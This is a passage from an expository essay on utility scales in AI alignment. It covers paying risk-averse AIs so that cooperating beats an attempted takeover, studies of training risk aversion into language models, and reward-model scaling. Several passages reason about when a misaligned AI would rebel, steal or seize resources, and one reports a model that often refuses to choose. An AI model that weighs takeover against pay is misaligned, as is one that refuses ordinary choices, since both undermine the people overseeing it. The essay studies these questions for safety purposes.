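The philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill base a safety proposal on this difference in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026). They imagine an AI with a goal nobody intended, such as making paperclips. It can try to take over the world, or cooperate with people and spend its pay on paperclips. Resources such as money and computing power help with almost any goal, so AIs with very different goals would all prefer more resources. They could still differ in curvature, which determines how much people would have to pay them to cooperate.

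Suppose the AI thinks an attempted takeover has a 50% chance of success and would leave it with nothing if it failed. If its utility is linear in resources, it values the attempt as much as a guaranteed half of the universe, so people must offer it more than half. If it also thinks there is only a 51% chance that they will pay, the offer must exceed about 98% of the universe (0.5/0.51 ≈ 0.98). Thornley and MacAskill object that even an offer of half the universe would be ruinously expensive, would give a misaligned AI enormous power, and might not be believable.

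Now suppose the AI's utility for wealth of w dollars is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w).

This function rises with every dollar but never reaches 1. The universe is worth so many dollars that its utility is almost exactly 1, so the takeover attempt has an expected utility of 0.5. A promise of x dollars that the AI trusts at 51% has an expected utility of 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)). The two are equal when

e^(−0.01x) = 1 − 0.5/0.51 = 1/51,

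which gives x = 100 × ln 51, or about 393.2. An offer of $394 is therefore enough. With future payments discounted at 10% a year, Thornley and MacAskill calculate that this comes to a wage of about 10 cents a day.

Neither option dominates the other, because the payment gives a better chance of reaching any amount up to $394 (51% against 50%) and the takeover attempt gives a better chance of reaching any larger amount (50% against zero). The curved function reaches 0.98 at $394, so the smaller amounts determine the choice of the AI with that function. For the linear AI, almost all the utility lies above $394.

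In general, if the AI assigns probability p to being paid and q to a takeover succeeding, the price is (1/α) × ln(p/(p − q)), where α is the Arrow-Pratt coefficient, here 0.01. With q at 50%, a p of 90% lowers the price to about $81, and a p of 50.1% raises it to about $622. If p is 50% or less, no offer works. An AI with a utility function this curved hardly cares about the size of a large prize and mostly wants the best chance of getting something.

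The price can still be affordable when an AI's utility function is far less curved. If α is 10,000 times smaller, the price is about $3.9 million. Over ordinary sums, this AI chooses almost as if its utility were linear in money. For example, it finds a sure $1,000 about as good as an even chance of $2,001 or nothing.

Thornley and MacAskill recommend this family of functions, which have constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), because A equals α at every level of wealth. Giving the AI an extra c dollars turns its utility into e^(−αc)u(w) plus a constant. That is a positive affine transform, so the AI makes the same choices whether it is rich or poor. Trainers can therefore tell which choice between gambles is correct without knowing how much wealth the AI believes it has. An agent with square-root utility would become less cautious as it got richer. Slides from MIT (2015) show that an investor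 with CARA utility should put the same amount into a risky asset at any level of wealth.

### Limits of the proposal

An AI that is nearly certain a rebellion would succeed will rebel whatever people offer, because no promise can be more credible than its own chance of success. Thornley and MacAskill reply that less powerful AIs, or the same AI at an earlier stage of training, will probably come first, and that these will be less confident. People could pay them to reveal their real goals or to do safety research. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the proposal a way to get help before the most dangerous systems arrive, and those systems would still need some other safeguard.

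Too much curvature also causes problems. Suppose the AI can steal $10 with a 99% chance of success, or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. When α is 0.01, stealing has an expected utility of about 0.09 and cooperating about 0.50. When α is above about 0.072, stealing has the higher expected utility, because $10 already gives the AI more than half of its maximum possible utility.

Even the recommended AI can be extremely cautious about losses. In another of Thornley and MacAskill's examples, it likes blue paperclips and dislikes red ones, and it would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. An AI this cautious about human welfare might disobey any instruction that slightly raised the risk of a disaster. They argue that paying the AI often removes its incentive to disobey, because it can use the money to reduce the harm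 from a disaster, but they accept that this doesn't fully solve the problem. They advise against giving an AI with CARA the goal of maximizing welfare, and would instead have it follow instructions within constraints.

The variable over which the utility curve is drawn matters too. Developers might prefer to train an AI to be cautious about points in a score they control, because points cost nothing. But an AI could be cautious about points while its utility is linear in paperclips, and it would still have a reason to rebel. Thornley and MacAskill conjecture that training with real resources avoids this. If an AI's utility is linear in paperclips and it knows that each dollar buys one paperclip, it can't rationally be cautious about dollars. Training it to be cautious about dollars should therefore also change how it values paperclips.

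Thornley and MacAskill argue that an AI with diminishing marginal utility in money need not stop working hard once it has some. Their AI gains more utility in going from $10 to $11 than from $1,000 to $1,001. This means only that the AI prefers an even chance of $11 or $1,000 to an even chance of $10 or $1,001, and it implies nothing about how hard the AI will work. They are relying on the modest interpretation of von Neumann-Morgenstern utility, as an index of choices between gambles and not a measure of felt intensity. They add that hedge funds already use bonuses to get traders who are cautious with their own money to take risks with the fund's.

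Work that people can't yet evaluate, such as some safety research, is harder to buy. Thornley and MacAskill suggest audits, debates between AIs, and paying later, once people can judge the work. With the same probabilities as before, a five-year delay raises the price only to about $633. Curvature helps because a probable later payment can outweigh the attraction of takeover. But paying later works only if someone can eventually recognize good work and the AI expects this to happen.

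### How curved current language models are

In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) measured certainty equivalents by offering language models a choice between a sure number of game tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or none. They varied the sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens and presented each choice 50 times. For OpenAI's full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens with GPT-4.1 to 9.29 with GPT-5.1 and 9.49 with GPT-5.6. They count 9.49 as exact risk neutrality on their measure.

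They found a similar trend across a wider range of tasks, and think newer models are more consistent because they more often calculate each gamble's expected value and choose the larger. Many of these models treat a gamble as a set of numbers, regardless of the prizes or any legal or moral constraints in the scenario. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 is an exception because it is more cautious and more sensitive to the type of decision. Claude Opus 5.5 is even more cautious and often refuses to choose.

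The three other leading models they tested for stability hardly changed their answers when the researchers reworded or reordered the question. The certainty equivalent of Opus 5 shifted by as much as 1.46 tokens, depending on whether it saw the sure amounts together or one at a time. Its answers also varied more between identical runs, with a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens against at most 0.034 for the others. (The paper's text describes Opus 5 as the most stable of the four, but these figures show that it is the least stable.)

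A model that maximizes the average of whatever number appears in the question can change its choice when that number is rescaled. For example, given a choice between a sure 4-acre square plot of land and an even chance of a 9-acre square plot or nothing, it takes the gamble, which averages 4.5 acres. If the question instead gives the plots' side lengths, as 2 units and 3, the gamble averages 1.5 units and the model takes the sure plot. Its apparent risk neutrality therefore depends on which quantity the question uses. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't separated a model's attitude to risk from how much it values each additional unit of a good, and that they tested only even odds.

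A single certainty equivalent also can't show whether one curve explains all of a model's choices. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) fitted many kinds of utility function to the choices six small models made between random gambles, then used the best fit to predict further choices. The best-fitting curves were often not concave. They predicted 94% of the further choices for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but only 60% for a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, where random guessing would get 50%. When the fit is this poor, the model's choices may be very noisy, or they may not come from any such curve, in which case there is no right scale for an observer to find.

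In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) found that reasoning models tend to make close to rational choices that depend little on the order of the options or on whether the question mentions gains or losses, while conversational models are sensitive to both. Their comparisons of open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning is a key cause of the difference, which fits the evidence that newer models calculate expected values.

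Developers who train a model for good conduct may also change its curvature without intending to. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 models and found that training them to be harmless, helpful and honest makes them more risk-averse. A 10% increase in a model's ethics score reduces its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%.

### Whether training can set the curve

None of these measurements shows how a model would treat a chance to seize enormous resources. Developers can't train for that case directly, because they can safely offer only small gambles. Suppose an AI starts with nothing, and its utility follows the CARA curve up to $100 and then continues in a straight line at the same slope. It would choose correctly between any gambles with prizes up to $100, but it would still demand about half the universe to give up a 50% chance of takeover. Whether training on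 small gambles can produce the whole curve therefore depends on how the network generalizes.

Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested this with Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters. They trained it on gambles with prizes of at most $100, using the CARA function with α = 0.01 to determine the correct answers. They then offered it toy versions of the choice between cooperating and rebelling, with stakes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger than in training. Thornley co-authored this paper and the character-training study below.

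| Training method | What the model learns from | Rate of choosing to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1,000 worked answers | about 70% |
| Tie training | The same, with 300 questions replaced by ones that have equally good best options | about 70% |
| Direct preference optimization | 600 pairs of a CARA answer and a risk-neutral one | 52% |
| Activation steering | A vector added to the model's internal activations | 39% |

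Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in two other sizes of Qwen3 and in models from Google and Meta. According to an earlier abstract of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, the learned caution partly carried over to gambles over computing time, lives saved and money for a user, and steering worked better on Meta's Llama than on Qwen or Gemma.

The rise from 2% to 70% shows that training on small gambles affects behaviour at stakes the model wasn't trained on. But the best-trained models still failed to cooperate in about three choices out of ten, which is too often for safety, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method is not yet a reliable failsafe. The test also can't fully distinguish a model that has learned the curve from one that has learned to pick the likelier prize when a question has a familiar layout.

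Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, examined that possibility by never training on the layout. They described the desired character in a constitution, a short list of first-person statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", together with the CARA function. They wrote 12 versions, varying the number of worked examples, whether the statements described an identity or a procedure, and whether they listed values along the utility curve.

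A frozen copy of the model was given the constitution and acted as teacher. The student, which wasn't given the constitution, wrote responses to 960 open-ended situations in areas such as personal finance and charity, and learned to match the probabilities the teacher gave to the words in those responses. Dhoot and colleagues left out menus of two options with numerical probabilities, to keep that format for the test. They trained two Qwen models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, and two Gemma models, with 12 and 31 billion.

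In one test question, the model has $70,000 in the bank. The first option gives an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 14% chance of losing everything. The second gives a 78% chance of gaining $890,000 and a 22% chance of losing everything. The second has a much higher average gain, about $679,000 against $14,000, but the CARA agent takes the first because it has a lower chance of losing everything.

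On questions like this, the Gemma students almost matched their teachers, while the Qwen students improved much less. The order changed when Dhoot and colleagues altered the format. They buried the decision in a longer task, required a tool call, replaced the probabilities with words such as "likely", or asked the model to divide a budget freely. The best students of the two Qwen models then chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time on average, while models trained with Zhang and colleagues' methods did so 46% to 57% of the time. On Gemma, those methods did as well as character training or better. The Qwen comparison somewhat favours character training because it uses the best of 12 students.

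The failures suggest that both approaches can teach a model a habit instead of the utility curve. When there was no menu, models trained on the benchmark often answered in the format of their training examples and put the whole budget on the gamble. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma student made the opposite mistake, answering without calculating and being too cautious on every question designed to test whether it had learned the right degree of caution. A CARA agent with α at 0.01 should choose a 50% chance of $100 over a sure $37, but not over a sure $39. A model that always takes the sure amount gets only the second choice right.

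Describing an identity worked better than describing a procedure on all four models, and adding worked examples usually made the results worse. General knowledge scores hardly changed. But all four models became more likely to prefer immediate rewards, the largest consistent side effect that Dhoot and colleagues found. If that preference also applies to real payments, it would raise the price of the deferred offers that Thornley and MacAskill suggest for work people can't yet evaluate.

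## Tradeoffs between several goals or cases

Many agents care about several things at once, or about the same thing in several places. Suppose a delivery agent serves a northern and a southern district and values a day by the total number of parcels it delivers. It can deliver 4 parcels in each district (4, 4), or none in the north and 9 in the south (0, 9). Neither option involves chance, but the choice still depends on spacing, because the agent must decide whether 5 more parcels in the south make up for 4 fewer in the north.

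### Rescaling the total or rescaling each component

An unknown increasing transform of an option's total value does not change which option the agent chooses. But if the transform applies to each component of that value before the agent adds them up, it can reverse the choice.

| Calculation | Value of (0, 9) | Value of (4, 4) | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the counts | 9 | 8 | (0, 9) |
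| Add the counts, then take the square root | 3 | 2.8 | (0, 9) |
| Take the square roots, then add | 3 | 4 | (4, 4) |
| Raise 2 to the power of each count, then multiply | 512 | 256 | (0, 9) |

In the second row, the transform changes the totals but not their order, so every choice between bundles stays the same. In the third row, the ranking within each district also stays the same, but the agent switches to (4, 4).

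The last row comes from a remark about multiple criteria decision making (MCDM), where the usual model adds up a value for each criterion. Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, point out that applying the same increasing transform to all the values does not preserve this model. However, multiplying the exponentials of the values ranks the options the same way as adding the values, because the product is the exponential of the sum. Changing the values is therefore harmless if the rule that combines them changes to match, which fits the view that a goal is a variable plus a rule.

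Rescaling each component separately can change the rate of exchange between them, which Hicks and Allen called the marginal rate of substitution. Suppose the agent is delivering 1 parcel in the north and 9 in the south. If it adds the counts, it will give up 1 southern parcel for 1 more northern parcel. If it adds their square roots, the marginal values are 1/2 in the north and 1/6 in the south, so it will trade at a marginal rate of 3 southern parcels per northern one. A transform of the total leaves this rate unchanged, but separate transforms h₁ and h₂ of the components multiply it by h₁′/h₂′, which can be any positive number. An observer who knows each component only up to its own increasing transform therefore knows only that the rate is positive.

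An observer who knows each component of a goal only up to a monotone rescaling can be sure that one option is better than another only if it is better on every component. If each option is ahead on some component, stretching the scale of one component far enough makes the option that is ahead on it win. This rule is the counterpart of first-order dominance between gambles, and it settles few choices when there are many components. If the components of two options vary independently, one of the options is ahead on both of two components half the time, but on all of ten components only one time in 512.

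An observer who knows that the same transform h applies to both districts can settle a few more cases. The sum h(x) + h(y) is then twice the expected utility of an even chance of x or y, so first-order dominance applies. For example, (9, 5) has a larger sum than (4, 8) for every increasing h, because 9 exceeds 8 and 5 exceeds 4. But the recovery theorems allow a different transform for each hidden variable.

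Developers face the same problem when a reward model scores several attributes of a response. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained a reward model on attributes such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity, and one version of it returns the mean of the scores. They wanted the language model to improve on all the attributes together, so that it would be harder to get a high reward with a poor response. How well a mean does this depends on the scales. Suppose one response scores 4 for helpfulness and 0 for coherence, and another scores 1 and 2. The first has the higher mean, 2 against 1.5. Replacing every score with its square root keeps the order within each attribute, but the first response now has the lower mean, 1 against about 1.2. Best-of-N selection needs only the correct order of the final rewards, but ordering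 the responses correctly on each attribute doesn't guarantee that.

### Rewards that add up over time

Reinforcement learning agents usually maximize a sum of rewards, so each time step's reward is a component of the total. Suppose an agent is rewarded for each parcel it delivers, and it can deliver either none today and 9 tomorrow, or 4 on each day. Taking the square root of each day's reward switches its choice from the first plan to the second, while taking the square root of the total doesn't change its choice. A reward that ranks single days correctly can therefore still lead the agent to choose the wrong two-day plan.

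Discounting makes the scale harder to infer from an agent's choices. If tomorrow's reward counts δ times as much as today's, an agent whose reward is the true count waits for the 9 parcels when 9δ > 4 + 4δ, or δ > 0.8. An agent whose reward is the square root of the count waits only when 3δ > 2 + 2δ, which would require δ > 2. An observer who sees an agent choose the steady plan can't tell whether it is impatient or values each extra parcel on the same day less than the one before.

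### How observed tradeoffs supply a scale

An observer who sees enough choices between bundles can recover the component scales. Debreu proved this in 1960 in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (Debreu 2013, a reprint), which uses one mathematical result to derive cardinal utility for choices between gambles, choices that are themselves partly random, and options with several independent components.

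As an example of the third route, suppose an agent cares about parcels, fuel saved and its driver's rest, and we hold rest fixed. We ask how many parcels with no fuel saved would be as good as 0 parcels with one litre saved, and the agent answers 1. We then ask the same question about 1 parcel with a litre saved and about 4 parcels with a litre saved, and it answers 4 and 9. The steps from 0 to 1, from 1 to 4 and from 4 to 9 are each worth one litre to the agent, so they are equal in value. The step from 4 to 9 is therefore half as large as the step from 0 to 4, as it is on the square-root scale. An agent that values every parcel equally, and a litre as much as 3 parcels, would answer 3, 6 and 9.

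This procedure uses no gambles, and each answer is only a judgment that two bundles are equally good. It also works on a recovered variable, because the parcel numbers are only labels. An observer who saw 0, 1, 2 and 3 instead of 0, 1, 4 and 9 would reach the same conclusion about the steps.

The reasoning assumes that a litre is worth the same whatever the number of parcels. *Separable Preferences*, a set of lecture notes from MIT, gives the exact conditions. The agent's preferences must be complete, transitive and continuous, at least three components must matter to it, and each component must be able to vary continuously. The main condition is independence: when two options differ only in some components, which one the agent prefers never depends on the values they share in the others. Under these conditions, a sum

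u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ)

represents the preferences. If another set of functions v₁, …, vₙ also does so, then vᵢ = a·uᵢ + bᵢ for every component, where a is positive.

The constant a has no subscript because changing the unit of only one component would change the exchange rates between components. Each component has its own bᵢ because adding a constant to one component adds the same amount to every option's total. *Conjoint axiomatization of the Choquet integral for heterogeneous product sets* (2016) describes this as comparability of units but not of absolute levels. A buyer can judge whether a gain in a car's top speed is worth a given loss in fuel economy, but the claim that the car's speed is better than its fuel economy has no meaning in the additive model.

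Independence fails, for example, when someone who values left shoes, right shoes and parcels will give up parcels for a left shoe only if there is a right shoe to go with it. No sum of separate values fits this preference. With only two components, independence isn't enough to guarantee that a sum fits. Wakker (1991) says in *Additive Representation for Equally Spaced Structures* that Debreu added a "hexagon condition" for this case. Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, uses the Thomsen condition, which requires that if (a, t) is as good as (b, s), and (b, v) is as good as (c, t), then (a, v) is as good as (c, s). Any additive preference satisfies this, because writing the first two indifferences as equations between sums, adding them, and cancelling the values of b and t gives the third.

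Parcels come in whole units, and real observers see only finitely many choices. Wakker notes that for finite sets the exact conditions for an additive model form an infinite sequence, so nobody has a straightforward way to test them. Finite data also don't fully determine the scale. Bouyssou and Pirlot give the example of five rods compared singly and, in a few cases, laid end to end in pairs. Lengths of 14, 15, 20, 21 and 28 fit all the comparisons, and so do 14, 16, 17, 18 and 29. The second and third rods together are exactly as long as the first and fourth under the first set of lengths, but longer under the other. Similarly, if an agent values the two districts alike, a single choice of (0, 9) over (4, 4) shows that the step from 4 to 9 is larger than the step from 0 to 4, but not by how much.

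For plans that extend over time, Peter Fishburn added a condition that makes the scale the same in every period: if two plans share their first day, moving that day to the end of both must never change which plan is better. *Separable Preferences* shows that the agent then maximizes a discounted sum, with a unique discount factor δ and a reward that is unique up to a positive affine transform. An observer who saw enough choices between plans of three days or more could therefore tell impatience from diminishing value.

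A scale obtained from tradeoffs need not match one obtained from gambles. Suppose an agent always exchanges northern for southern parcels one for one, but ranks gambles by the average square root of the total. Its tradeoffs give the true count as the scale for each district. But if it delivers nothing in the north, it will demand a 2/3 chance of 9 southern parcels before giving up a sure 4, just as the square-root agent does. These preferences satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. The usual economic model of choice over time rules out such agents by using one curve for both risk and tradeoffs between periods, which has led to interest in more flexible models, according to the MIT notes. Cardinalists who say that a goal includes a scale therefore need to specify which choices the scale should explain.

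### Why rankings of responses cannot pick the best model

Language models have a component for every prompt. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) consider a developer who has preferences between whole models but only has data on which of two responses to the same prompt is better. They prove that no algorithm can use such data to pick the most preferred available model for every possible preference and every set of available models.

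The proof needs only two prompts. Suppose only two models are available, and model A gives the better response to the first prompt while model B gives the better response to the second. Two developers agree about which response to each prompt is better, but one cares more about the first prompt and prefers A, while the other cares more about the second and prefers B. Both produce the same data, however many comparisons they make, so the algorithm must give them the same model, and one of them gets the model they like less. The true-count and square-root agents likewise agree about which of any two counts is better, but they choose differently between (0, 9) and (4, 4).

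In the main example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, and its rival makes small improvements in spelling and style on two other prompts. The rival wins on two of the three prompts, but if the medical correction is worth 100 and each small improvement is worth 0.2, the rival is much worse overall.

The theorem matters only if training involves tradeoffs between prompts, because a model that gave the best response to every prompt would be better on every component. Whitfill and Slocum argue that training does involve such tradeoffs. They followed 100 validation examples during direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but 27% of the prompts ended with a higher loss than they started with. Some of these increases may reflect poor generalization to unseen prompts rather than a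 tradeoff between prompts. The theorem also concerns guarantees for every possible preference, so rankings could still be good enough most of the time.

The Bradley-Terry model used in current methods gives developers a scale by turning the frequency of each preference into a reward gap, but Whitfill and Slocum object that frequency is a poor guide to importance. Nearly everyone will prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake to the same response with it, and accurate health advice to dangerous advice. If 99% choose the better response in both cases, the model assigns both improvements a reward gap of about 4.6. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair, which is too few to calculate a frequency, although a reward model can partly make up for this by learning from similar pairs.

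### Asking people what an improvement is worth

To get the missing information, Whitfill and Slocum borrowed a method from experimental economics. They asked five labelers for their willingness to pay, meaning the most they would be happy to spend to get the better response instead of the worse one. The labelers gave more than 25,000 such judgments on conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models. They reported that this took 6% to 10% longer per example than ranking alone. One high value, 6.34, was for a question about data structures where the worse response was only a spreadsheet error message. One low value, 0.13, was for two responses that both explained the term "nuclear family" adequately.

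The training method then chooses rewards so that the difference between the rewards of two responses is as close as possible to the stated payment w. It minimizes the sum of

(r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)²

over all the judgments, where x is the prompt, y the worse response and y′ the better one. Whitfill and Slocum proved that with enough data, maximizing the average of this reward yields the most preferred available model. The reward is unique up to one positive multiplier and a separate constant for each prompt, which is the same freedom that Debreu's theorem leaves. The constants make no difference to the choice, because every model has to answer every prompt.

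On judgments kept out of training, a model trained on payments predicted payments with 55.92% lower squared error than a model trained on rankings. This shows that the payments contain a consistent signal. It is weaker evidence that they measure importance, because only the first model was trained to predict them. Whitfill and Slocum also found that the distribution of payments was more peaked than the logistic distribution they take Bradley-Terry to imply. But Bradley-Terry's assumption concerns random error in judging a given pair, and it does not restrict how importance varies across pairs.

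The most direct test used two models that differed on only three prompts, so that labelers could say which model they preferred overall. Over 401 trials, the payment-based version of DPO favoured a model the labeler liked at least as much as the other 90% of the time, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. The two methods disagreed in only 48 trials, where the figures were 92% and 33%. Rankings were usually enough in this setting, and payments corrected about half of the cases where rankings fell short.

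In a simulation where an existing reward model supplied the true values, training on exact reward differences gave a 50% higher average reward than training on only their signs. Training on the differences did better after 2,000 steps than ordinary DPO did after more than 14,000. No human labeler gives exact differences, so this result is closer to an upper limit on the benefit. Whitfill and Slocum also trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on the real payments.

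| Measure | Ordinary DPO | DPO with payments |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the response people preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| The same, for differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, for differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

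The pattern fits the theory. Payments hardly changed how many pairs the model got right, but shifted its successes from matters of style towards the pairs that people cared about more. On Arena-Hard, wins rose by 55%, from a very low base. Overall accuracy was close to 50%, hardly better than guessing, and depended heavily on how strongly training penalized departures from the original model. With a weaker penalty, the payment-based method reached 65% and ordinary DPO 50%, while both scored 34% with a stronger one. The two methods scored nearly the same on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

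Money supplies the scale only if each dollar is worth the same as the last. Whitfill and Slocum assume this throughout, and it is plausible for small sums. But if giving up the fifth dollar hurts more than giving up the first, an improvement someone would pay $5 for is worth more than five times as much as one they would pay $1 for. Payments would then be an increasing but nonlinear function of importance, so importance would still be known only up to a monotone rescaling.

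The labelers also never paid anything, though Whitfill and Slocum cite research which found that hypothetical and real payments are not very different. Exaggerating every amount by the same factor only changes the unit, but exaggerating safety improvements more than stylistic ones would change the tradeoffs. The labelers agreed with one another only about 67% of the time on a small shared set. To make their answers comparable, the researchers divided each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation, which also removes any real difference in how much people care.

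### Pooling the comparisons of many people

Whitfill and Slocum treat the developer's preferences as the target, so the labelers are only a source of evidence. If developers instead want to satisfy users on average, they also need to know how much each outcome matters to different people. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how much average utility developers can lose by knowing only people's comparisons. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves.

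They assume that every user assigns each response a utility between 0 and 1, and prefers x to y with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))).

Here β measures how reliably people choose what they like better, and has nothing to do with the penalty strength that also goes by that letter. They proved that if each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

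even with infinitely many users. The bound is about 1.08 when β is 1, 2.5 when β is 5, and close to β/2 for larger values.

The proof describes a population whose comparisons contain no useful information. When β is 5, about 2.5% of users in this population assign a utility of 1 to one special response and 0 to all the others. The remaining users assign 0 to the special response and 0.01 to each of the others. The difference in utility is 100 times as large for a minority user as for a majority user, but the probability curve flattens out for large differences, so the minority user's choice probabilities are only about 39 times as far from 50-50. With these proportions, every response wins exactly half of its comparisons, so no method can find the special response except by luck, even though its average utility is about 2.5 times that of any other.

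If each user makes several comparisons, a method could in principle use patterns within one person's answers. The same bound holds, however, for methods that rarely choose a response that loses to every other in head-to-head votes, including the usual methods. Gölz and colleagues compared two of these, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and Nash learning. RLHF fits one reward model to everyone's comparisons and trains the language model to maximize the predicted reward. Nash learning has no reward model and seeks a mixture of responses that no other permitted mixture beats in an average vote. DPO is equivalent to RLHF in their analysis.

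| Method | Distortion with no limit on training | Distortion when the model must stay close to the original |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | At least about β, and at most of order β² | Grows at least exponentially with β |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |

An example for the exponential case has three responses, a, b and c, with β set to 10. One user in 5,000 assigns a utility of 1 to b and 0 to the others, while everyone else assigns 1 to c, 0.1 to a and 0 to b. If c appears in the comparisons 25,000 times as often as a or b, the rewards for a and b depend almost entirely on how often each beats c. Both nearly always lose, but b wins slightly more often because a few users strongly prefer it, so it gets a higher reward than a. This matters when the model can't simply choose c. If the original model almost never produces c and has to stay close to its old behaviour, training moves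 it towards b, even though a's average utility is about 500 times higher.

Real data are unlikely to be this lopsided, and the proof depends on a mismatch between the responses people compare and those the original model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether RLHF can do as badly when the two match. An ordinalist who follows Robbins would object to the calculation itself, because averaging utilities across users assumes that one person's 0.01 and another's 1 are on a common scale. Without such a scale, a loss in average utility is undefined. This objection doesn't apply to the two-prompt proof, which concerns one developer's choice between two models.

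### Ranking whole models instead

An ordinalist can accept the two-prompt proof but reply that the developer should have ranked whole models, since the goal concerns them. Such a ranking determines which available model is best without a scale. Debreu's theorem strengthens this reply because, under its conditions, a sufficiently rich ranking of bundles also determines the scales of the components. Willingness to pay can also be expressed as a ranking of bundles. A labeler who would pay at most $5 for a better response is indifferent between the worse response with an extra $5 and the better response without it. The dollar plays the same role as the litre of fuel. On this reading, Whitfill and Slocum show that developers need comparisons across prompts, which can be purely ordinal.

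Comparing whole models takes a lot of labeling. With 20 prompts and 2 possible responses to each, there are 1,048,576 ways to answer them all. If the value of a model is a sum over prompts, 20 numbers, one of which only sets the unit, are enough to rank them all. Without that assumption, finding the best of M available models takes M − 1 comparisons, and each comparison is slow because the judge has to consider every prompt on which the models differ. Whitfill and Slocum suggest that a labeler might need weeks to decide between GPT-4o and Grok 3, which is why their test of whole-model preferences used only three prompts.

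The public leaderboard Chatbot Arena ranks whole models, but each vote compares two responses to one prompt, and the site combines the votes by fitting a single Bradley-Terry model. Gölz and colleagues show that the top model on such a leaderboard could be about β times less useful to the average user than another model on the list. The gap could be larger if the site shows some pairs of models much more often than others, and Chatbot Arena does show new and highly ranked models more often.

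Comparing only two prompts at a time is a compromise that takes less work. A labeler could say whether correcting a medical error on one prompt matters more than fixing the spelling on another, without considering the rest. This relies on independence, meaning that the tradeoff between two prompts doesn't depend on the model's answers to the others. Independence may fail where the stakes are highest. For example, a developer who would withdraw a model after a single dangerous answer gains little by correcting one such answer while another remains, but a great deal by correcting the last. No list of separate values for each prompt can represent that preference, so the developer would have to compare whole models.

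## When the direction of the variable is unknown

In most of the examples so far, the observer knows which end of the variable is high. The recovery theorems do not determine its direction. If an engineer guesses wrong and builds a machine to maximize the recovered variable, the machine will minimize the true one.

### What survives a reversal

If h is strictly decreasing, then h(x) is less than h(y) whenever x is greater than y, so every comparison between sure outcomes is reversed. A machine that maximizes the negative of the parcel count delivers 0 parcels if it can, and 4 if its only options are 4 and 9. A more capable machine may do worse, because it has more options and may find one that delivers fewer parcels.

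Some facts hold whichever direction the variable runs. The observer still knows which outcomes tie, that 4 parcels lies between 0 and 9, that 0 and 9 are the extremes, and that the gap between 0 and 9 is larger than the gap between 4 and 9. The observer can also tell when one of two gambles first-order dominates the other, but not which one is better. With only this knowledge, the observer can avoid the worst outcome by choosing one in the middle, but that also rules out getting the best.

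### Why one gamble cannot settle the direction

The table shows that a machine with a reversed goal can still make the right choice between two gambles.

| Version | Value of a sure 4 | Value of an even chance of 0 or 9 | Choice | Choice between a sure 4 and a sure 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True count | 4 | 4.5 | Gamble | 9 |
| Square root | 2 | 1.5 | Sure 4 | 9 |
| Negative | −4 | −4.5 | Sure 4 | 4 |
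| Negative root | −2 | −1.5 | Gamble | 4 |

The negative root has the wrong direction and the wrong spacing, and on this gamble the two errors cancel. Negating an agent's utilities reverses all its strict preferences, so the negative root always gives the opposite preference to the square root. It therefore gives the same preference as the true count on exactly those gambles where the square root gives the wrong one.

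The true-count agent gambles when the chance of 9 parcels is above 4/9, or about 44%. A machine that maximizes the negative root gambles when that chance is below 2/3, or about 67%, so both gamble between those figures. An engineer who tested the machine at 50% and 60% would see it choose correctly both times, even though it ranks delivering nothing above delivering 9 parcels.

A better test uses a pair in which one option dominates the other, such as a 60% chance of 9 parcels against a 50% chance of 9 parcels, with nothing otherwise. The 60% chance has the higher expected value under every increasing version of the variable, and the 50% chance has the higher expected value under every decreasing version. A choice between two sure outcomes works for the same reason.

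The Arrow-Pratt coefficient of risk aversion can't be used to determine the direction of a utility function. Negating the function changes the sign of both derivatives in the coefficient, so their ratio stays the same. The square root and its negative therefore have the same coefficient, even though an agent with the first utility function avoids risk and an agent with the second seeks it.

The direction is easier to identify under the median rule, which some ordinalists favour, because a decreasing transform of any shape reverses comparisons of medians. An agent that maximizes the median of the true count prefers a 60% chance of 9 parcels to a sure 4, while one that maximizes the median of any decreasing transform of the count prefers the sure 4. An observer who knows that an agent follows this rule can therefore learn the direction from a single such choice.

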